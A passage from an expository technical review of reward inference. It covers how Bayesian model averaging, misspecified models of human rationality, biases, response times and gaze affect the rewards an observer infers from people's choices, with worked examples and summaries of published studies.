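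The log-odds with salience sum to zero, so Boltzmann rationality fits these choices exactly, with rewards of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 2 for C. An observer who accepts that model concludes that C is best for the person, but C is the worst of the three. Xing shows that this can happen whenever the default adds a fixed amount for each option, as a general preference for short answers or a familiar format would.

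The ratio O is undefined when the rational model is compared with an unrestricted model, in which every pair has its own default and the three log-odds can take any values. The choice probabilities that the rational model can produce form a surface in the three-dimensional space of all possibilities, and a surface has no volume, so its prior probability is zero. Giacomini and colleagues exclude such cases from their large-sample result, and Heck and Davis-Stober also consider only restrictions that leave some volume.

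A *Laplace approximation*, which treats the posterior as a bell curve around the best fit, shows what happens instead. The calculation is new here and does not come from any of these papers. With n choices for each pair, a model's probability for the data is approximately

p(data | M) ≈ p(data | best fit of M) · c_M · n^(−d/2),

where d is the number of free parameters and c_M depends on the prior but not on n. The rational model has two free parameters, since only differences in reward matter, and the unrestricted model has three. Both fit about equally well, so the odds in favour of the rational model grow roughly in proportion to n^(3/2) / n, or √n.

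Suppose the observer's prior under the unrestricted model gives each of the three log-odds an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rational model uses the same prior, restricted to log-odds that sum to zero. Under the unrestricted model, the sum has a prior standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73, and a posterior standard deviation of about 4/√n. If the observed sum is zero, the Bayes factor is the first divided by the second, about 0.43·√n.

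| Choices per pair | Bayes factor for the rational model | Its weight, starting from 0.5 | Its weight, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 430 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

In a real sample, the observed sum would differ slightly from zero, which typically lowers the Bayes factor by about a fifth without changing how it grows.

Multiple-prior averaging doesn't prevent the error. The unrestricted model allows any reward function, so it adds nothing to the lower probability that C is better than A. That lower probability is therefore about equal to the weight on the rational model. An observer who starts with equal weights will report a lower probability of 0.98 after 10,000 choices per pair, although A is actually better than C by one unit. Even an observer who starts out very sceptical of rationality will eventually report the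 same lower probability.

The outcome changes if the observer includes a third model, in which each option has both a reward and a fixed salience of unknown size. Choices cannot distinguish this model from the rational one. If both have the same prior over choice probabilities and all three models start with a weight of one third, the unrestricted model's weight shrinks towards zero and the other two approach one half each. The lower probability that C is better than A then approaches 0.5 instead of 1. The observer has this protection only if they thought of salience beforehand, because the choices would have given no sign of it.

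An irregular bias is easier to detect. Suppose the highlighting adds 2 to C's log-odds against B but only 1 against A. The log-odds then sum to −1, and the Bayes factor is about 6 to 1 against the rational model after 100 choices per pair and more than a trillion to 1 against it after 1,000. Small irregularities can take much longer to detect. If the sum is 0.1, the odds favour the rational model by about 10 to 1 after 1,000 choices per pair and still by about 2 to 1 after 10,000, even though the model is false and will eventually lose all its weight.

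### Contests that choices can settle

Choice data can decide between two behavioural models only by refuting one of them. A model that gains weight only because it allows fewer patterns of choice may still produce a wrong estimate of the reward.

| Contest | Example | Effect of unlimited choices |
|---|---|---|
| Only one model can produce the choices | Fixed rewards against a separate default for each pair, when the log-odds do not sum to zero | The other model loses all its weight |
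| Both can, but one allows a smaller share of the possibilities | Usually picking the cheaper item, against any frequencies | The stricter model gains by a fixed factor |
| Both can, but one has fewer free parameters | Fixed rewards against a separate default for each pair, when the log-odds sum to zero | The simpler model takes all the weight, rightly or wrongly |
| Both allow the same choices, with the same prior over them | P against S, or reward alone against reward plus fixed salience | None |

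An observer who can change the conditions of choice may be able to distinguish between models that fit the original choices equally well. Suppose the screen now highlights A instead of C. If salience is the cause, the log-odds of A over C rise from −1 to 3, and the person picks A 95% of the time instead of 27%. A model with fixed rewards and no salience cannot produce both figures, so it soon loses its weight. This works only if the observer assumes that highlighting doesn't make an option better for the person. Otherwise, "A with highlighting" could count as a new option with a higher reward, and a purely rational model would again fit all the choices. The assumption is easy to accept for a coloured border on a screen, but harder for a label such as "recommended by doctors", which may influence people because it tells them something true about the option.

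## What happens to the average when every model is wrong?

Giacomini and colleagues prove that false models lose their weight, but they assume that at least one candidate can produce the person's true choice probabilities. This is doubtful for real people. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human behaviour and behaviour simulated with the standard models. When no candidate fits, the observer can still calculate posterior weights that add up to 1, and the resulting average does not reveal that every model is wrong.

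Whether a model fits depends partly on how freely the reward may vary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that if every action in every state can have its own reward, Boltzmann rationality can produce any behaviour in which every action has nonzero probability. It can fail when the same reward has to explain several choices, for example when each item has one fixed reward in all comparisons.

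### Where the posterior settles

Let q(a) be the probability that the person picks option a, and p(a) the probability of that pick under a model with particular rewards. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the model is from the person's choices:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(a) · ln( q(a) / p(a) ).

The divergence D is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Over n independent choices, the model typically gives the data a probability about exp(n·D) times smaller than the true probabilities do. If two explanations differ in divergence by 0.01, 1,000 choices multiply the odds in favour of the closer one by about exp(10), or 22,000.

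Robert Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the parameter values with the smallest divergence, whether or not the model is true, if the observations are independent and some technical conditions hold. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended this in 2006 to models with infinitely many parameters. In 2012 they showed that, in large samples, the posterior is roughly a bell curve around the best fit, with a width that would be right if the model were true but can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, if a person repeats each choice ten times out of habit and the observer counts every repetition as a new choice, the posterior is about three times too narrow.

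If one model's best fit is closer to the observed choices than any other's, the average eventually puts all its weight on that model. But closeness here depends only on choice probabilities, so the closest model may imply a reward that is far from the true one.

### A ranking that reverses

Xing's three-item example, which failed the cycle test, shows how this can happen. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and attention β that varies from pair to pair, the choices are:

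| Comparison | Attention β | Log-odds | Actual share of picks | Share under the best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The person picks the better item more often in every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry fit puts B (1.11) above A (0.98). When all pairs are equally common, the model ranks items by how often the person picks them in total. In 100 comparisons of each pair, the person picks A about 120 times, B 128 times and C 52 times. B comes first because the difference between B and C is easy to see, so the person picks B over C very often.

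More data make the observer more confident in the wrong ranking. If the prior on the rewards is flat and the observed choices match the true frequencies, the posterior probability that B is better than A is about 76% after 100 choices per pair and 99% after 1,000. Even when the true rewards are rescaled to fit the choices as well as possible, they fit worse than the reversed ranking, with an average divergence of 0.070 per choice compared with 0.042. An observer who considered only these two explanations would favour the wrong one by about 5,000 to 1 after 100 choices per pair.

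Xing also shows that the best fit depends on how often the observer asks about each pair. If the observer asks for 150 comparisons of A with B and 100 of each other pair, the fitted model ranks A first again, although nothing about the person has changed. If the model could produce the true choice probabilities, the mix of questions would affect only how precise the estimates are.

A set-identified model can be wrong in the same way. Suppose each item also has a fixed salience between −1 and 1. The log-odds must still sum to zero around the cycle, so the closest fit to the choices is the same as before. The reward difference between A and B can now be anything from −2.12 to 1.88. This range includes the true difference of 1, but it is centred on −0.12. When the two models are averaged with equal weights, the lower probability that B is better is about 0.5, and the lower probability that A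 is better is about 0.

### When small model errors cause small reward errors

The person in Xing's example is far from Boltzmann-rational. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) consider whether a nearly correct model would lead to a nearly correct reward. They prove one theorem that supports this idea and another that undermines it.

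For the encouraging theorem, let θ be the numbers that describe the reward, with θ* the true values and θ̂ the estimate. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the divergence between the person's choices and those that the assumed model predicts at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person meets. The theorem assumes that a single reward fits the person's choices best under the true behavioural model. It also assumes that, under both the true and the assumed model, the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards in θ at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Hong and colleagues call this condition strong log-concavity.

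With unlimited data, the estimate θ̂ has the smallest divergence of any θ. Because of the curvature, a reward at distance d from θ̂ has a divergence at least c·d²/2 larger. The true reward's divergence is D, so its distance d from θ̂ must satisfy c·d²/2 ≤ D.

Suppose the true reward difference between A and B is 1 and the person has a default of 0.1, which model P ignores. The divergence is about 0.001. If the observer knows that the reward difference lies between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045. The theorem then limits the error to 0.21, and the actual error is 0.1.

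Strong log-concavity is harder to justify when people plan ahead. It requires, roughly, that once an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it doesn't become attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares. Going up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6, so an ordinary noisy planner violates the condition. Requiring a single best-fitting reward also rules out the ambiguity from potential shaping, which Hong and colleagues set aside as a separate problem.

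The discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any finite record of actions, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every possible reward. Each recorded action is also the one this person is most likely to take. Yet the observer's squared error in inferring the reward is more than half the largest possible. The researchers construct this person by making the recorded actions, and a tiny interval around each, much more likely under the true reward, while changing almost nothing else.

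Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the bias must fall exactly on the actions the observer happened to record. A typical record of this person's behaviour would contain mostly other actions. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible person and dataset, but it gives little reason to expect large errors from ordinary biases.

### Which errors common models tolerate

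The distance between reward parameters can be a poor measure of error. Suppose one reward function gives A 10.01 and B 10, and another gives A 10 and B 10.01. The values are almost the same, but the two functions rank A and B in opposite orders. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) criticises Hong and colleagues on this point. It uses a different measure, which ignores differences due to scale, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. This measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when their rankings are opposite.

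By this measure, a nearly correct model of human choice can still lead to a badly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to a reward error arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and choice probabilities that change continuously with the reward, as they do under Boltzmann rationality. It also requires that the possible rewards include every reward function of some fixed size, and that the assumed model can produce the observed behaviour. Because of this last condition, the theorem is mainly about models that fit the behaviour but infer the wrong reward.

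In the example with A and B, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 50.25% of the time under the first reward function and 49.75% under the second. A tiny bias could therefore reverse the inferred ranking. But the person would lose only 0.01 by getting the worse option, so an error of 1 on this scale may do little harm. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that weaker guarantees may be possible.

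In their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when the observer would still identify the best policy, or rank all policies correctly. They again assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that data is unlimited and that the observer's model can produce the behaviour. They distinguish two noisy models. In one, which they call Boltzmann-rational, the person values each action as if she would act optimally afterwards. The other, *maximum causal entropy*, is the economists' version from the example of the coast.

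| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is true |
| Boltzmann-rational, optimal afterwards | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely in every state | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong β |

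The middle row is compatible with Xing's example, where the better item is always the more likely pick and the inferred ranking is still wrong. Skalse and Abate's result lets an action's reward vary freely from state to state, so an observer could fit each comparison separately and find the right winner each time. If A must have the same reward against B as against C, as in Xing's example, the model can no longer produce the choices, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

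### A slightly wrong discount factor

No model in the table is guaranteed to lead to the correct optimal policies if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor. The woman in the earlier example gets a reward of 1 for each month at the coast, has a discount factor of 0.9, and chooses the coast with log-odds of 0.9. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89, and that her reward depends only on where she lives, infers a monthly reward of 0.9 / 0.89, or about 1.01, which is only 1% too high.

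An observer who doesn't restrict the reward can add any shaping term calculated with γ = 0.89. One such term lowers the value of being at the coast by 100 and leaves the value of being in town unchanged. The rewards are then 89 for moving to the coast, about −10 for staying there, −99 for leaving, and 0 for staying in town. These rewards explain her choices perfectly if γ is 0.89. But if the observer then uses them to plan for her with the correct factor of 0.9, moving to the coast for good is worth 89 − 0.9 × 99.9, or about −0.9, while staying in town is worth 0. The observer would advise her to stay in town, although she likes the coast.

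Skalse and Abate prove that an error below 0.5 on their scale can't be guaranteed, however close the two discount factors are. The theorem holds for every behavioural model in which potential shaping doesn't affect choices, provided that actions affect where the person ends up. Planning with a discount factor of 0.89 doesn't restore the guarantee, because the person's true reward might contain large shaping terms. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for observers who are slightly wrong about what actions lead to.

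These theorems depend on allowing every reward function. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards can remove the problem. For instance, if only one transition brings any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. But the restriction has to be true of the person, and her choices may not show whether it is.

Hong and colleagues come to a milder conclusion about discounting because they assume that the reward is unique. For finitely many states and k actions, they bound the divergence caused by using γ′ instead of γ by

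2·k·R · |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)),

where R is the largest possible size of a reward. Under strong log-concavity, this also bounds the reward error. But for the woman at the coast the bound is about 3.6, while the actual divergence is about 0.00001. The theorem does show that the error disappears as γ′ approaches γ, but this bound is far too loose to tell an observer how accurate a particular estimate is.

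Larger mistakes about planning can matter even without an unusual shaping term. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a poor reward because she cannot see the better one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the poor reward is nearly as good as the better one.

### Certainty between equally wrong models

If two models are equally far from the person's choices, Bayesian averaging usually gives nearly all the weight to one of them in large samples, rather than splitting it between them, and which one gets it depends on chance. Ziheng Yang and Tianqi Zhu, who study how to infer evolutionary trees, showed this in 2018.

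Suppose one model implies that A is better and that the person picks it 60% of the time, while the other implies that B is better and that she picks A 40% of the time. In fact, she picks each option half the time. Each pick of A multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 1.5, and each pick of B divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend on how many more times she happened to pick A than B. That difference is typically about 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000. With equal prior weights, the chance that one of the models has more than 99% of the weight is 27% after 100 choices, 91% after 10,000 and 99% after a million.

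Yang and Zhu find the same behaviour in models with free parameters, provided that their best fits make different predictions. P and S do not behave this way if they share a prior over the choice probabilities. If one model is slightly closer to the truth, it eventually gets almost all the weight, but the observer may first become confident in the other. For example, if the person picks A 50.5% of the time, the first model is better, but after 10,000 choices there is still a 13% chance that the second has more than 99% of the weight.

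Keeping every prior within a model's identified set does nothing about this, since it leaves the weights between models as they are.

### Proposed repairs

Statisticians have proposed several other ways to set the weights. Bayesian *stacking*, developed by Yuling Yao and colleagues in 2018, chooses the weights so that the mixture predicts held-out choices as well as possible. For the person who picks A half of the time, it gives the two models about equal weights, and the mixture matches her choice probabilities almost perfectly. Stacking improves the predicted choices but does not generally improve the inferred reward. The mixture has a mean reward difference of about 0, which is right if she is indifferent. If A is better by 1 but a default of −1 offsets this, she makes the same choices, so stacking gives the same weights and the inferred reward is wrong. Stacking cannot distinguish P from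 S either, because their predictions are equally good.

A *tempered posterior* raises the probability of the data to a power below 1, so that each choice counts for less. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017) choose the power by how well the posterior predicts new data. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson (2019) derive it from how far the data may plausibly differ from the model, which in effect caps the number of choices that count. *Bagged posteriors*, which Jonathan Huggins and Miller have studied for model selection, average the posteriors from many resampled versions of the data. In the example of two equally wrong models, the chance that one of them gets more than 99% of the weight after 10,000 choices falls from 91% to about 2% with bagging, and to practically zero with tempering that makes the 10,000 choices count as 100.

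Both methods can improve predictions by keeping several models in use, but they don't correct the inferred reward. In Xing's example, they change how sure the observer is of the Bradley–Terry model's best fit, but move the fit itself very little or not at all. The table gives the probability that B is better than A, calculated for choices that match the true frequencies.

| Posterior | 100 choices per pair | 1,000 | 10,000 |
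|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Bagged | 70% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Tempered to count as 100 per pair | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Bagging only delays the false certainty. It accounts for variation between samples, but a larger sample has the same bias. Tempering can prevent the false certainty by limiting how much the evidence counts, but someone has to set the limit, and the same limit would discard good evidence if the model were true.

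The observer can also add a permissive model that can produce the choices, such as the unrestricted model with a separate default for each pair. After 100 choices per pair, the data typically favour it over Bradley–Terry by thousands to one. The predicted choices are then right, apart from sampling error. The inferred reward becomes less misleading but no more informative, because the lower probabilities that A is better than B and that B is better than A both fall to zero.

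The true model in Xing's example is also permissive, but it does recover the ranking. It lets attention vary from pair to pair and has no defaults, so the majorities show that A is better than B and B is better than C. It rules out cycles of majorities, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the log-odds have independent priors centred on zero, these cycles make up a quarter of the possibilities, so the true model gains a factor of 4/3 over the one with separate defaults. If these two models and Bradley–Terry start with equal weights, Bradley–Terry's weight approaches zero and the lower probability that A is better than B approaches 4/7, or 0.57. Nearly all of that support comes from the observer's prior belief that attention, rather than a default, might explain the person's choices.

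## What have experiments with people and simulated people found?

Xing specified the true rewards in the three-item example, which is the only reason we know that the Bradley–Terry ranking is wrong. With real people, the observer is usually trying to find out the true reward. Researchers can therefore score an inferred reward only if they know the true one, either because they programmed a simulated person to pursue it or because they set it themselves, for example by paying participants for correct answers. *Human irrationality* uses simulated people for this reason. If researchers instead asked real participants about their rewards, they would have to interpret the answers, and the results would not reveal whether they had misjudged people's biases in doing so.

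When the true reward is unknown, researchers can check whether a model predicts choices or agrees with human judges, but a model can do both and still infer the wrong reward.

### Inferring biases and rewards together

An observer who doubts Boltzmann rationality can add specific biases to the behavioural model and infer them along with the reward. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for people who may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. In their examples, someone walks through a small town to find a place to eat. They use hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a meal falls with the delay d in proportion to 1/(1 + k·d). A nearby treat can therefore seem better than a more valuable meal farther away.

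Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6, and a meal at a vegetarian café two steps past the doughnut shop is worth 10. Four steps before the shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 6/5, or 1.2, and the meal's is 10/7, or about 1.4, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal's discounted value is only about 3.3, so she goes in. A *naive* person does not foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* person does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

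The observer starts with a prior over rewards, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of person, and applies Bayes' rule to the route. This is ordinary averaging with a single prior, even where several explanations fit equally well. In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A model that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and that the café trip was noise.

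Nobody can say which conclusion is right, because Evans and colleagues had no true reward to compare them with and used human judges instead. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54%) thought the person preferred the café. This is weak evidence of agreement, since it is hard to distinguish from an even split.

Their other two experiments support the model better. In one, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and had gone to the café before, and they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of the route. In the other, 71 people wrote their own explanations without being given that background. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three of four explanations highest.

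Agreement with human judges shows that the model shares their assumptions about behaviour. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that people cannot have learned those assumptions from observation alone, this agreement is not independent evidence that the inferred reward is correct.

### Learning the bias from behaviour

Specifying biases by hand leaves out any that nobody has thought of. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to learn from a person's behaviour how that person plans. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around grids with seven squares that brought rewards or penalties. Six planned without noise: one optimally, two with hyperbolic discounting, one looking only a few steps ahead, one overconfident about where each move would lead, and one underconfident. The other six were noisy versions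 of these.

The researchers used a neural network to model behaviour. It took a grid and a reward function and produced a policy, and they adjusted it to match the simulated behaviour. Because they knew the true rewards, they could measure how much true reward an optimal planner would collect if it optimized the inferred rewards.

An observer cannot separate a person's planning from their rewards using behaviour alone, so the main versions of the method add an assumption. In one version, the observer knows the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids and infers the rest. In another, the observer assumes that people plan almost optimally, so the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner and is then adjusted together with the rewards. Both versions also assume that a person plans the same way in every grid, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

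| How the observer modelled planning | Share of the possible reward, averaged over the 12 kinds of people | Share of an optimal person's actions predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned it from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned it, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
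| Learned it with neither kind of help | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The version with neither kind of help best predicted actions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, yet it recovered almost none of the reward. Good predictions under changed conditions therefore do not show that an observer has found what someone wants.

The researchers describe their findings as mixed. When the simulated person planned optimally, replacing the network with an exact planning algorithm raised the share of reward from under 90% to 98%. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of its flexibility. Their full results are more favourable to learning than this suggests, because the exact algorithm averaged 72% over all 12 kinds of simulated people, less than either of the main learned versions. It achieved 88% to 99% with biased but noiseless people but only 9% with noisy people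 who had no other bias, so in these grids ignoring noise did much more damage than ignoring a bias in planning.

### When mistakes are informative

Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues (2022) tested how the assumed level of rationality, β, affects reward inference in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*. They estimated a separate β for each type of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons, in simulations and with real people. Assuming too high a β greatly increased errors in the inferred reward, while fitting β to data helped even when people also had systematic biases.

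An observer who assumes too high a β reads too much into each choice. Suppose A's reward is either 1 higher or 1 lower than B's, and the person picks B. If β is 1, this choice multiplies the odds that B is better by 2.7. An observer who assumes that β is 5 multiplies them by 148, so one careless choice can outweigh several careful ones. To estimate β, the observer needs tasks where the reward is known, since choices otherwise reveal only the product of β and the reward.

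If an observer knows exactly how people are biased, their behaviour can reveal more about their reward function than perfectly rational behaviour would. *Human irrationality* tests eight kinds of bias in 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. The true reward function is one of 64 equally likely candidates. The observer knows the bias, watches up to 30 steps and computes the exact posterior. The score is the log loss, −ln of the probability given to the true reward function. It starts at 4.16 and would reach 0 if the observer became certain of the true reward function.

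For seven of the eight biases, at least one strength of bias led to better inference than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. Strong optimism about uncertain outcomes led to the best inference. These results are for the best strength of each bias, so they don't show its typical effect. Extreme biases often made inference worse.

A perfectly rational person may behave the same way under many different rewards. She always picks A whether Δ is 1 or 3, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time when Δ is 1 and 95% of the time when Δ is 3. The paper's example is a driver who changes lanes. If she plans well, she may make the same manoeuvre whether or not she likes speed, but if she is short-sighted and likes speed, she may try to overtake even when it gains her nothing.

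This benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the observer treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, the posterior could be worse than the prior, so ignoring the behaviour would have been better. An observer who knew the kind of bias but only roughly its strength still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

### Recent work on foresight and beliefs

The 2019 and 2021 studies used small artificial environments. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road and used an earlier study's data on 47 people driving on a simulated highway. Standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan over the whole future, whereas the new method assumes that they look further ahead at some times than at others.

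The method trains several planners that share one reward function but count rewards over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 in the road-crossing task. A separate network gives each planner a weight in every situation. On episodes held out from training, the method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrian's actions, compared with 54.9% for the standard method. In the highway task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

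This is good evidence that foresight varies, but not that the inferred reward is more accurate. Kim and colleagues tested how well their method predicted actions, not how well it recovered the games' scoring rules, and they report that their reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method. The better predictions therefore seem to come from the model of planning. The inferred depth of planning was also correlated with participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsivity, so it has some relevance outside the games. The weights on the planners describe how far ahead people look in a given situation, so they differ from the weights an observer gives to rival models of a person.

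Researchers can infer beliefs more easily if they fix the reward. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses four experiments with 382 participants in total. The experimenters chose one of two cages of balls at random, with known probabilities, and drew balls from it. In two experiments, participants said which cage was more likely and could earn a bonus for being right. In the other two, they stated a probability.

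Suppose cage A has a one-third chance of being used and contains two red balls for every blue one, while cage B contains equal numbers. If four of six balls drawn are red, the sample has the same proportions as cage A. Yet the probability of A under Bayes' rule is only 41%, because B was more likely initially. An observer who assumed that everyone calculates correctly might attribute a person's choice of A to noise or to a liking for A. The bonus makes a liking for A implausible, so a habit of ignoring the initial probabilities is a better explanation.

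Mu and colleagues find that Bayes' rule was the best single model of the participants, though many gave too much weight either to the sample or to the starting chances. On average, participants' chance of being right was more than 96% of a perfect Bayesian's, so a systematic bias can have little effect on accuracy. Like the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe, the analysis assumes that participants wanted to be right. Without such an assumption, only combinations of beliefs and rewards can be inferred from choices.

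### How people compare behaviour

When people train an AI system by comparing short clips of its behaviour, developers usually assume that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how well the system acted. They measure this by the clip's *regret*, which is the amount of future reward lost through poor decisions. If actions have certain outcomes,

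regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of a situation to someone who acts optimally from then on. The probability of preferring the first clip is Boltzmann-rational with minus the regret in place of the reward.

Suppose a system receives a reward of −1 for every step it takes, and two clips each start with it five steps from its goal. In one clip, the system moves two steps closer, and in the other it moves two steps further away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

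Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a grid world whose true reward the researchers had set. The regret model predicted these comparisons better than the summed-reward model did, and the reward functions learned with it produced policies that earned more of the true reward. The policy result makes this more convincing than a good fit alone, because it was measured against the true reward and not the comparisons. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons made according to regret determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes do not.

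The regret model requires people to recognise good decisions, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the task. Where chance plays a part, it also requires them to judge the decision rather than the result. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket, for example, gets a good result from a bad decision. The researchers suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that instructions influence which they judge. If so, the right behavioural model depends partly on how the question is asked. The two models make identical predictions if outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same situation and continue to the end of the task, so comparisons of this kind can't distinguish them.

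The Chatbot Arena votes can only be used to test how well a set of scores fits them, since nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Xing found an excess of cyclic patterns in the votes whether the minimum for including a pair was 50, 100 or 200 votes. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, partly from sampling noise, and no single cycle stood out. The test doesn't show whether any language model's rank is wrong.

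### Response times

A choice between two options provides one number, its log-odds, which combines reward with attention and defaults. The time a person takes to choose provides a second number. Xing examines an earlier experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference between the options, but it was a difference in angle rather than in what people wanted.

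People varied greatly in how closely their choices followed the difference. One step of difference added 0.45 to the log-odds of picking the better bar for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 for the most sensitive, so at a difference of one step they would pick it about 61% and 94% of the time, respectively. An observer who assumed the same β for both would infer a difference six times as large for the most sensitive participant, although both saw the same bars.

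Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but almost none about the size of the difference. A single response time contained 0.035 bits about the size. Specifying one of the four possible sizes takes up to 2 bits, so an observer would need many response times to infer it.

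Xing suggests that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that is hard to see. The experiment supports this only in part, because both bars were always visible. The *drift–diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions, shows the difficulty. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. If v is the average speed at which evidence favours A, a is the threshold and the noise has a standard size, then

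log-odds of A = 2·a·v, and average decision time = (a/v)·tanh(a·v).

If the log-odds are 1, an average time of 1 second implies that a is about 1.04 and v about 0.48, while an average time of 4 seconds implies that a is about 2.08 and v about 0.24. The observer can therefore tell a cautious person from a hasty one. But v depends on both the reward difference and how easily the person notices it. A large difference that is hard to notice and a small one that is obvious can produce the same v, and therefore the same choices and times.

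Response times can reveal some defaults. If a default gives A a head start, the person reaches the threshold for A sooner, so she picks A faster than she picks B. If the default makes evidence for A build up faster, the times for the two picks have the same distribution, and the observer cannot tell the default from a real reward difference. Response times would therefore help to decide between models P and S only if the observer had reason to think that defaults work as head starts.

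*Time Will Tell*, by Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer (2021), makes weaker assumptions about noise. It assumes that people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference in value between the options, and that the noise in this perceived difference averages to zero. Under these assumptions, A is at least as good as B if, for every time limit, the person picks A within the limit at least as often as B. Each time limit corresponds to a size of perceived difference, so perceived advantages above any given size are at least as common for A as for B. The average perceived difference therefore can't favour B, and neither can the true difference, because the two are equal.

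Choice frequencies alone do not justify that conclusion. Suppose B is better by 1, but the person perceives A as better by 1 on 73% of occasions and B as better by about 6.4 on the rest. She usually picks A, but she picks B much faster when she does choose it. Within a short enough time limit she picks only B, so the condition fails and the observer correctly refrains from concluding that A is better. A constant default like the one model S allows would violate the assumption that the noise averages to zero, which could lead the observer to the wrong conclusion.

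### Gaze

The bar experiment also recorded where people looked. For the same true difference, looking at one bar a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of true difference. Xing treats this as an example of a default, since the extra looking did not make the bar closer to the target angle.

An observer could use gaze to correct for such a default, but only by assuming that looking influences the choice and not the reverse. People may also look longer at an option because they are about to pick it. When they choose between things they want, they may look longer at the one they like more, so correcting for gaze could remove part of their preference. An experiment that controlled how long each option was visible would provide better evidence.

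### Decisions under uncertainty

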